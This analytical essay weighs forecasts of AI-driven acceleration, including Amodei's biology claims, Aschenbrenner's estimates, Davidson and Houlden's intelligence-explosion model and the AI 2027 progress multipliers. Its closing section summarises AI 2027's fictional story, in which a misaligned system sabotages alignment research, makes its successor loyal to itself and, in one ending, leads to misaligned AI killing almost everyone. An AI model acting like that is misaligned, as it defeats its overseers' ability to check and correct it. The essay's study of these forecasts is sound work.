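The most common objection to Amodei's forecast is that trials and regulators set the pace at which discoveries become treatments. Amodei replied in 2024 that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge trial to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life. Drugs that work very well go faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks his forecast is compatible with each drug taking about a year, with many drugs in trials at once.

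The statistics partly support Amodei's argument. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. But a larger effect does not always shorten the trial. The COVID trials gave quick results because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's has to continue until enough of the untreated patients develop the disease, even if the drug works perfectly. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, and hopes for biological markers that would show early whether a treatment works. Researchers would still have to establish that the markers predict outcomes decades later.

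By June 2026, Amodei was more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and warns that without reforms AI will "jam or overload" it. He wants agencies to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dosage, early markers in place of long-term outcomes, and comparison groups built from existing data.

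If each drug takes seven to eight years after discovery, no drug that AI discovers during the forecast period could be ready within 5 years. To meet the 10-year version of his forecast, the drugs would have to be discovered in the first two or three years. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on political decisions as well as on AI, unless the new drugs work so well that existing shortcuts are enough. Biological knowledge could still advance by a century within the forecast period, with the treatments following later.

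### Which years this gives

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could take much longer. Adding 5 to 10 years to 2026 gives 2031 to 2036, which matches his remark that the medical advances might arrive "7-12 years from now".

He has given several dates since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and used 2027 as his working example. Fortune (2026) quotes him giving the same estimate in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he also put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90%. The policy essay predicts powerful AI if current trends continue for "only a year or two longer". In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure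 most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

| Date of statement | Arrival of powerful AI | Resulting years |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| January 2026 | Possibly in 1 to 2 years | 2032 to 2038 |
| February 2026 | In 1 to 2 years | 2032 to 2038 |
| February 2026 | 90% likely within 10 years | Up to 2046 |
| By June 2026 | In a year or two, if trends continue | 2032 to 2038 |
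| September 2026 | Years counted from the statement itself | 2031 to 2036, for curing most major diseases |

His earliest date for powerful AI has slipped by about a year, from 2026 to 2027. This fits what he told Patel, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In September 2026 he was still giving 2031 to 2036 as the dates for the medical results.

If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the early end of that range leaves less than four years for the medical advances, compared with at least five in the 2024 essay. The September statement may be looser, since curing most major diseases is a smaller task than a century of biology. But the same essay calls for slower AI development, which would delay the start further.

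The claim has grown to include the economy. *The Adolescence of Technology* refers to a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade, but the argument from a few great discoveries in biology does not cover economic progress. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei considers economic growth of 10% to 20% a year. If the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, a decade at those rates would bring 48 to 92 years' worth of growth. He cautions in a footnote that many effects on society may come a few years after powerful AI.

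MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much weaker claim. Their decade begins soon after AI research effort matches the human total, and they allow for a further delay of a few years before technology speeds up. If AI reached that level in 2045, at the end of the two-decade period they consider likely, the century of progress could be completed as late as the second half of the 2050s.

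## A decade of AI progress in a year

Several writers expect AI research to speed up sooner and by more than biology, because it happens on computers and doesn't require animal experiments or clinical trials. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that automated researchers could probably fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year, and that even this seemed conservative. In his forecast, the speed-up starts with AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means AI that could replace a very capable remote worker, including an AI researcher.

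Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Ten years at that rate make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. But growing compute contributes about as much as algorithms do, so a decade of algorithmic progress equals about five years of overall AI progress. This is why he compares that decade of algorithmic progress to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years.

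### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. At a dollar per chip-hour and the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, these could generate about a trillion tokens (pieces of words) an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so the chips would match nearly 200 million people. Half the chips would run experiments, leaving the equivalent of about 100 million researchers. He expects each to work at 100 times human speed not long afterwards.

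A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers at the time. Aschenbrenner rounds the increase in research effort to a million-fold and projects a tenfold speed-up from it. If the pace of research rises as a power of effort, these figures imply an exponent of only one sixth. Redwood Research's formula, which raises labour to the power 0.55, would give a speed-up of about 2,000x. Even with the harsh 0.4 penalty for parallel work also applied, it would give 21x.

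Errors in the headcount therefore have little effect on the estimate. If Aschenbrenner has overestimated it tenfold, the same power of one sixth gives a speed-up of 6.8x instead of 10x. The estimate depends more on whether such a formula still holds when labour grows a million-fold and compute for experiments doesn't.

### His answers to the bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner considers compute the most important bottleneck, but he finds it hard to believe that automated researchers couldn't use it at least ten times more effectively. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only valuable experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He argues that most ideas can be tested at small scale, and that by then a "small" experiment could be the size of GPT-4. Each efficiency gain would also mean that the next experiments need less compute. Large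 training runs take months, but he suggests that a company could do only a few of them, or give up one of its five orders of magnitude of gains to train in days.

He accepts that ideas get harder to find, but points out that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. A million-fold increase in effort is far more than is needed to maintain the old pace.

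He also expects full automation to take longer than automating most of the job, because the last 10% of an AI researcher's work may be the hardest part. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" in his view, but he gives this schedule for a slower transition:

| Period | AI's role in research | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Engineer with blind spots | 1.5x to 2x |
| 2027/28 | Automates more than 90% of research | 3x or more |
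| 2028/29 | Full automation | 10x or more |

If each stage lasts a year, the three years bring about 15 years of algorithmic progress, ten of them in the last year. Ten years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year makes five orders of magnitude, which matches what he promises.

Aschenbrenner relies on the same automated researchers for much of the alignment research. A decade of alignment research in that year would help, but he expects AI to be superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, by the time it can do all of a researcher's work. People would then have to align systems that outperform them in many areas before they could safely use those systems to align others.

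### The first step in Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how likely such speed-ups are. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms, without more compute. Their model starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on.

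They first ask how much faster algorithms improve as soon as this happens. Their simple formula gives labour and compute equal weight and penalises parallel work. Making every researcher 30 times faster speeds progress up by

$$30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$$

and having 30 times as many of them adds a factor of

$$30^{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 2.8$$

for a total of about 15x. Surveys of AI researchers point to between 10x and 28x, though one of them had only five respondents. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower range, 2x to 32x with a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements by then.

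### Why it matters whether r is above 1

Better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, but finding them uses up the easy ideas. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Davidson and Houlden combine the two in a parameter called *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software "doubles" when a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same compute, or gets an equally valuable improvement in their quality.

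In their model, the time to double software changes with each doubling by a factor of

$$2^{p(1/r - 1)}$$

where $p$ is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. Doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23, times faster, since they duplicate each other's work and share the same compute. If $r$ is 2, each doubling is 1.11 times as hard as the one before, so it takes 10% less time. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling is 1.52 times as hard, so it takes 23% longer.

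Suppose software normally doubles every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and full automation makes this eight times faster. The first doubling then takes about 11 days. Keeping $r$ constant and ignoring any limit to how good software can get, the formula gives:

| *r* | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 months | Under a month |
| 1 | 3.75 months | 3.75 months |
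| 0.5 | 11 months | 7.6 years |

At the usual pace, ten doublings take two and a half years. With an $r$ of 0.5, the company completes the first ten in less than half that time, but by then the speed-up is gone and a doubling takes three months again. The next ten take three times as long as normal, because the usual pace depends on growing staff and compute.

Davidson and Houlden's median for $r$ is 1.2, which is barely above the threshold. They start from a measurement of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it several times:

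- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run
- down to 3, because compute for experiments stops growing
- down to 1.7, because some algorithms were discovered only when researchers got larger computers
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030

The estimate of $r$ depends more on the adjustments than on the measurement. Without the increase for improvements after training, the same calculation gives an $r$ of about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start. Aschenbrenner's rough figures, 100 times the efficiency for ten times the effort, imply an $r$ of 2, but he doesn't adjust for compute that stops growing. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

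### How far software can improve

Any acceleration has to end, because better algorithms can only get so much out of a given amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. Training their automated researchers might take about 10,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, which suggests that software could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matches the brain. It could improve beyond that because human learning isn't optimal, since people live too briefly to see much data and spend most of their time on things other than AI research.

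In the model, $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. An $r$ that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With the middle value for every input, software progress starts at 8 times its usual pace, peaks at about 9 times, and slows to a little over twice the usual pace within the year. Three years of overall AI progress takes about 11 months. In this case, the feedback loop adds little to the initial speed-up and mostly keeps it from fading for a few months.

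The probabilities come from running the model many times with inputs drawn from the whole range:

| Overall AI progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden thus give a decade of overall AI progress in a year a one-in-five chance. Aschenbrenner's forecast is for ten years of algorithmic progress, which they count as five years of AI progress. Its probability in their model is therefore between 20% and 60%, perhaps around 40%. They are less confident than Aschenbrenner, but the disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new kind of AI.

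All of these percentages assume that full automation has already happened and that the company in the model never pauses afterwards to understand what its AI has built or to check that it is safe. That is a strange assumption for a safety plan, which depends on people checking the work. But compute is also fixed in the model, and more chips would make progress faster. Davidson and Houlden call their estimate a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact figures.

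### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would get beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is about two years' worth at Aschenbrenner's rate. They argued that automating its researchers doesn't give a company more compute for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's formula already includes compute, but labour can make up for missing compute without limit, just as it can for missing laboratories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. With weaker substitution (equal weights and a substitutability of 0.5), even infinitely many researchers could only double the pace, so the initial speed-up would be 2x instead of 15x.

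Aschenbrenner replies that better researchers get more out of each experiment. If experiments became five times as informative for the same compute, the ceiling would rise from 2x to 10x, and a factor of five is within the range of savings his colleagues described. This is a good reply, but it amounts to claiming that labour can replace compute, which is the point in dispute. Nobody has tested that claim with anything close to a 900-fold increase in labour.

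Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling version of the objection that limited compute would slow automated research. Universities have tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet about a thousand people at the leading companies do most of the work that advances the best models. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics worked on other problems and none of them know the companies' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without getting far ahead. The rumour is weak evidence, but the point about unpublished methods seems right to me, and it makes academia a poor test of what a company's own AI researchers could do.

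Evidence from inside a company is also hard to interpret. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and finds that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, some of the acceleration would disappear in a software intelligence explosion, where compute doesn't grow.

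Growing compute can also inflate estimates of $r$. Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so they look better if compute grows after their discovery. That extra gain would disappear in an explosion with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In an invented example, a gain of about 3x shrinks to 2.5x when the new algorithms run at the old scale. That correction would lower $r$ by about a fifth, while the 2025 model cut it by almost half for a closely related reason. With the smaller cut, the model's median $r$ would be about 1.7 instead of 1.2. The companies have the data to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

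Ryan Greenblatt, who devised Redwood Research's formula, guessed in 2025 that full automation would speed up progress roughly 20x, with a 25th percentile of barely any acceleration. His central guess is well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 8x, and his 25th percentile is close to what the formula gives with weak substitution. Such a wide range is reasonable because the answer depends heavily on an untested assumption about compute.

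### What is a year of AI progress?

All of these forecasts measure progress in years at the usual pace, so their meaning changes if the usual pace does. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enormously:

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to reach Aschenbrenner's 100,000x without a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About 3.2x | 10 |
| Epoch AI | About 6x | 6.4 |
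| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10x | 5 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60x | 2.8 |

With Epoch AI's figure, achieving Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude in a year would take a 6.4x speed-up instead of 10x. With the highest figure, 60x a year, a 2.8x speed-up would be enough. The 60x figure comes from a LessWrong post about catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Commenters thought it was too high. A decade of progress at that rate would be almost 18 orders of magnitude, more than Davidson and Houlden think possible after full automation.

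Two estimates may agree on the facts but use different units. With Davidson and Houlden's three-month doubling time, software becomes 16 times better in a year, but they attribute only about a 3.2-fold yearly gain in effective compute to software. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The figure of 16 is larger because it counts smarter AI as an equivalent number of extra researchers.

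Measuring what AI can do, instead of how efficiently it was trained, avoids the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares an average year of progress at the frontier to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

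Davidson and Houlden compare their initial speed-up with progress from 2020 to 2024, most of which came before this change. If the index is a fair measure, three years of progress at the old pace take about 1.6 years at the new one, and ten years take a little over five. A forecast of three years of progress in one then means only about 1.6 times the current pace.

It can be hard to tell when AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change. Anthropic's may have the same cause, reasoning training, a year later. If so, the doubled pace is partly a one-time gain from a new training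 method, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it as though AI had caused it.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is therefore a poor unit for a year of AI progress, because the reasoning training done in that stage is probably why progress has been faster since 2024.

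According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only more compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. This is evidence against the even split between algorithms and compute that Davidson and Houlden assume. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress is worth eight years of AI progress instead of five.

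It is weaker evidence that algorithms can keep improving without more compute. The figure of $10^{26}$ is the number of operations used to train a model, and excludes the experiments from which Anthropic learned how to train it with so little compute. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research.

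## The progress multipliers in AI 2027

Davidson and Houlden's model starts with one jump in the pace of research, when AI takes over all of it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of automated AI research, has four multipliers, each with a date. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027. The scenario came out in April 2025 with two endings. In one, OpenBrain races a Chinese competitor, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down in October 2027 and aligns its systems.

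The multipliers come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*, which assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimates how fast AI would improve from then on if the company got no more compute for training.

| Milestone | What the AI does | Progress multiplier | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the company's best engineers | 5x | March 2027 |
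| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researchers | 25x | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250x | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any person | 2,000x | December 2027 |

In AI 2027, a company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its compute can run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. The same requirements for number and speed apply to the two kinds of AI researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher must also be "far better" than the company's best researcher, which means twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, counted in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's must be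 worth 16 times the best researcher's (four more doublings). Superintelligence has to meet roughly the same standard in every field, compared with the whole profession instead of one company's staff.

### 5x: a product of five guesses

The 5x depends on the idea, mentioned earlier, that researchers would use nearly free coding to save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a range for each of five effects:

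| Effect | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | The best project can have all the compute for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams redesign projects to need less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | AI catches bugs beforehand and stops failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | One run can test several things | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Less diversity | Copies of one AI share its blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

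The largest effect is that a superhuman coder would let the company's best team make use of more compute. Suppose that team has a fifth of the company's compute. AI 2027 guesses that giving it all of the compute today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one ended, and might go five times as fast. Research as a whole would gain less than that, because the other teams would have to wait.

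Multiplying the five ranges gives 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x. They think the figure could be higher, because a superhuman coder would also help somewhat in choosing experiments, or lower, because the same method gives an implausible answer for the next milestone.

All five effects are plausible, but none of the ranges is based on measurement. Multiplying them also assumes that the effects don't overlap, and they probably do. For example, stopping a failed run early saves less compute if the run was already small. Even the forecasters working on the scenario used different values. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion document on when the superhuman coder will arrive, Lifland put the coder's multiplier at 8.5x, with an 80% range of 2.5x to 40x, and Jurkovic put it at 5.5x, with an 80% range of 2x to 20x.

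### 25x: three methods and one rejected answer

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first extend the same list of effects with new ones for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning the right things from them. They estimate that having far more AI researchers think about each choice improves taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and that having better researchers improves it by a further factor of 1.5 to 5. The new effects multiply the coder's 5x by about 80, for a total of 417x. They write that this "feels too high" and give it little weight.

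Their preferred estimate changes a human company into an automated one step by step. They begin by making everyone work 30 times as fast. Each researcher then has only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, which they estimate would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of its normal rate. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They then add a factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, a factor of 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and a penalty of roughly a half because the copies are so alike:

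$$7 \times 3 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 \approx 26$$

The remaining method starts from a survey in which AI company staff imagined having 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5x for overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because they attribute only half of AI progress to algorithms, then multiply by the same 2.5 for quality to get 24x.

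AI 2027 describes the agreement between 26 and 24 as surprising and chooses 25. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because both calculations include the 2.5 for quality, so an error there would shift both results in the same direction. Also, only the step-by-step estimate has a penalty for lack of diversity. The survey needs one too, because its respondents imagined copies of every employee, whereas the superhuman AI researchers are mostly copies of each other. With the same penalty, the survey gives about 12x.

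The two methods also give different results for the part they both estimate, the effect of giving a company 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times the speed. The step-by-step method gives 21x, and the survey gives 10x. Davidson and Houlden's median for nearly the same situation is 8x.

The rejected 417x also casts doubt on the 5x for the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the result of multiplying guessed effects for the coder, but set that method aside for the AI researcher because the answer is too large. Multiplying also gave a larger answer in the survey, where the products of respondents' estimates for separate effects, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, averaged 14x, while their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged 5x. If multiplying effects exaggerates the coder's speed-up in the same proportion (on a logarithmic scale) as in these two cases, the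 5.8x should be between 2.6x and 2.9x.

### The surveys

| Respondents | Question | Typical answer | Use in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | How much faster would your research go with ten times the compute? | 1.2x to 2x | A reason to adjust the Slack answer |
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | 0.6x | The factor of 7 |
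| 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | How much faster would your company go if everyone were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median? | 6.25x, or 3.25x from research taste alone | The factor of 2.5, and the 250x |
| 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies, in March 2024 | How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed? | About 5x, from 1.5x to 20x | The 24x |

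The largest poll has the least influence. The people on Twitter answered a question about having more compute, while the forecast needs to know what happens when researchers have less. Their answers mainly suggest that their work depends on compute more than that of the six safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that research at the leading companies depends on it more still, so they lower the 0.6x from Slack to 0.4x and extrapolate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. (Their formula gives 26% for this, not the 22% they report. Correcting it would raise the final 26x to about 28x.)

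The final multiplier is sensitive to this adjustment. It would be about 50x with the unadjusted 0.6x and about 10x with 0.2x, the lowest of the Slack answers. The 0.4x also implies that progress is proportional to researcher speed raised to the power 0.6, close to the 0.55 for labour in Redwood Research's formula. It therefore shares that formula's weakness of allowing fast enough thinking to make up for any shortage of compute.

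The survey is much weaker evidence than the word "survey" suggests, because it consists of guesses from eight staff members who were friends of the forecasters. Nobody can test their answers, since no company consists entirely of its best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x before seeing the answers. They take the square root of the 6.25x because a real company already has a mix of people and about half of the improvement still to gain.

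### 250x and 2,000x: beyond the human range

The 250x depends on the eight staff members' estimate that research taste alone makes a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the factor twice:

$$25 \times 3.25 \times 3.25 \approx 250$$

AI 2027 leaves out engineering skill because it predicts that research taste will be the bottleneck once AI does all the coding. If taste were worth 2x per jump, the same calculation would give 100x, and at 5x it would give 625x.

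The calculation assumes that improvements in taste are as valuable above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the returns to taste show no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, and that it would be a coincidence if the ceiling lay just above the best person measured so far. This is a good argument that AI can do better than people, but it gives little evidence of how much better. They compare themselves to a caveman who has walked into the sea until it got too deep and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

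The 2,000x multiplier for superintelligence has even less support. AI 2027 defines a jump as the distance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and estimates that superintelligence is about 1.25 jumps further on. About half a jump of that is for becoming as good at every other cognitive task as at AI research. The first jump multiplied the speed of progress by 10, so another 1.25 would multiply it by almost 18. AI 2027 reduces this to 8 because improvements become harder to find, and multiplying the superintelligent AI researcher's 250x by 8 gives 2,000x.

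At this level it becomes unclear what the multiplier measures. It compares the company with people working unaided, but a superintelligence might make discoveries that people would never make, and its multiplier for those would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this problem.

### Four, 19 and 95 years without AI

To turn multipliers into dates, the forecast needs an estimate of how long each step would take people without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case this step takes no time. Otherwise their median is four years. They consider three cases: the AI only needs better training exercises (about two years), it needs exercises that take much more compute (about five), or it lacks some ability that requires new science (also about five).

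For the step to a superintelligent AI researcher, they assume that every doubling of all AI research ever done improves AI researchers by the same factor. They count research in years at the 2025 pace. An AI as good as the company's median researcher takes about ten years of such research in total, and a superhuman AI researcher takes five more. The total has then grown by half. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times:

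$$15 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx 34$$

That is 19 more years. Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. If the first five years were ten instead, the 19 years would become 60. The same calculation for superintelligence gives about 80 years using the middle value of each input, and the median in the simulation is 95 years.

The assumption about doublings corresponds to $r$ in Davidson and Houlden's model, and amounts to an $r$ of about 4, compared with their 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland give much more credit to algorithms that make new capabilities possible, as opposed to those that reduce the compute needed for existing ones.

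### Do the years fit into 2027?

An average multiplier for each step gives a quick check of the calendar. The multiplier grows by a constant percentage within a step, so a suitable average is the geometric mean of its starting and ending values. For the first step, this is $\sqrt{5 \times 25}$, or about 11.

| Step | Unaided years | Average multiplier | Calendar years | Simulated median | In the story |
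|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 5 months |
| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 79 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 707 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1 month |

The forecast passes this check. The small differences arise mainly because a company spends more of the calendar time near the start of each step, while the multiplier is still low. An exact calculation for $N$ unaided years, with a multiplier that rises from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as the work gets done, is

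$$N \times \frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

This gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the last two steps, as in the simulation. For the first step it gives 0.40 years, or 0.34 after allowing for the 15% chance of no delay.

The story is faster than the forecast in one place, the last step, which takes about one month in the story against a simulated median of almost two. The story's multipliers lead to a similar conclusion. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research goes 4 times as fast in March 2027, 10 times in June, 25 in August, 50 in September and 70 in October. If the multiplier rises smoothly between those months, and then to 250x in November and 2,000x in December, OpenBrain gets about 4 years of progress by August, 20 more by November and 70 in the last month. The first two figures are close to the unaided times of 4 and 19 years, but the 70 years fall short of the 95 for the last step.

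Adding up the simulated medians gives 0.76 years, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date is April 2028. The dates differ because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. If three steps each take one month with 60% probability and two years otherwise, the median for each step is one month, and the three medians add up to three months. But all three steps go quickly only 22% of the time, and the median for the total is 26 months. The steps in the forecast are also much more likely to be very slow than very fast, so adding their medians gives too short a total.

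The ranges are very wide. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for a superhuman AI researcher is March 2027 to March 2028. The range is May 2027 to 2034 for a superintelligent AI researcher, and June 2027 to after 2100 for superintelligence. The time the last step would take without AI help ranges from 2.4 years to a million years.

The simulation behind these ranges varies the unaided times but fixes the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. If the multipliers for the coder and the AI researcher were 3x and 12x, as some of the evidence above suggests, the first step would take almost nine months instead of five. That would delay the scenario but fall far short of refuting it. On the other hand, the simulation also ignores growth in compute, which would speed up progress.

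Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress after the coder. Their combined medians were 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the next, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation. Only three or four people took part, but their forecasts are a useful comparison because they did not build the model.

### A story faster than its authors expected

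Everything so far assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. When the scenario came out, the forecasters mostly expected one later. Kokotajlo's median was early 2028, Jurkovic's was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and FutureSearch's combined median was 2033. The 80% ranges all began in 2026 or 2027, but Lifland's and FutureSearch's extended beyond 2050.

The story uses 2027 because it was among the most likely single years. Lifland and Jurkovic's models gave medians of 2027 or 2028. They then moved their overall forecasts by up to three years to account for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy, but the story leaves out this adjustment.

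*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes an interview in which Lifland gave the scenario as a whole about a 20% chance of going at least that fast. A 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 would be alarming, but it is not a prediction that superintelligence will arrive by then.

Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if the superhuman coder came later, the steps after it would probably take longer too, because a long delay would suggest that progress between milestones is harder in general. Someone who agrees with Lifland's 2030 date for the superhuman coder therefore shouldn't simply add nine months and expect superintelligence before the end of that year.

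### How much alignment research the story contains

In April 2027, OpenBrain follows the alignment plan that Leike and Sutskever proposed at OpenAI in 2023. The company tries to align its current system, Agent-3, then checks whether it has succeeded, then uses Agent-3 to help align the next system. It starts the last stage even though the check was inconclusive. Its alignment team has about ten people with access to the most secret work, compared with 140 working on capabilities.

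Between April and the beginning of October, the multipliers in the story add up to about 12 years of algorithmic progress. If alignment research had sped up as much, those ten people would have done about 12 years of it. The story gives no multiplier for alignment, but implies a much lower one. Agent-3 is worse at alignment than at capabilities research, because OpenBrain trained it on very little alignment work and because good alignment work is harder to reward. People also have to decide which of its solutions are real and which only look good. Checking one day of its work takes them several days, so checking limits the pace however many copies OpenBrain runs.

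The next system, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotages some of the alignment research. In the ending where OpenBrain continues anyway, Agent-4 does a lot of successful alignment research in October and November, but uses it to make its successor loyal to Agent-4, so the research does not help OpenBrain.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. This reduces the multiplier from 70x to 20x. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, then hundreds more, and has an aligned system by January 2028. If alignment research went 20 times as fast for those three months, it would make five years of progress at the normal pace. The larger staff would add to this, as would the hidden discoveries about how neural networks work that researchers manage to extract from Agent-4.

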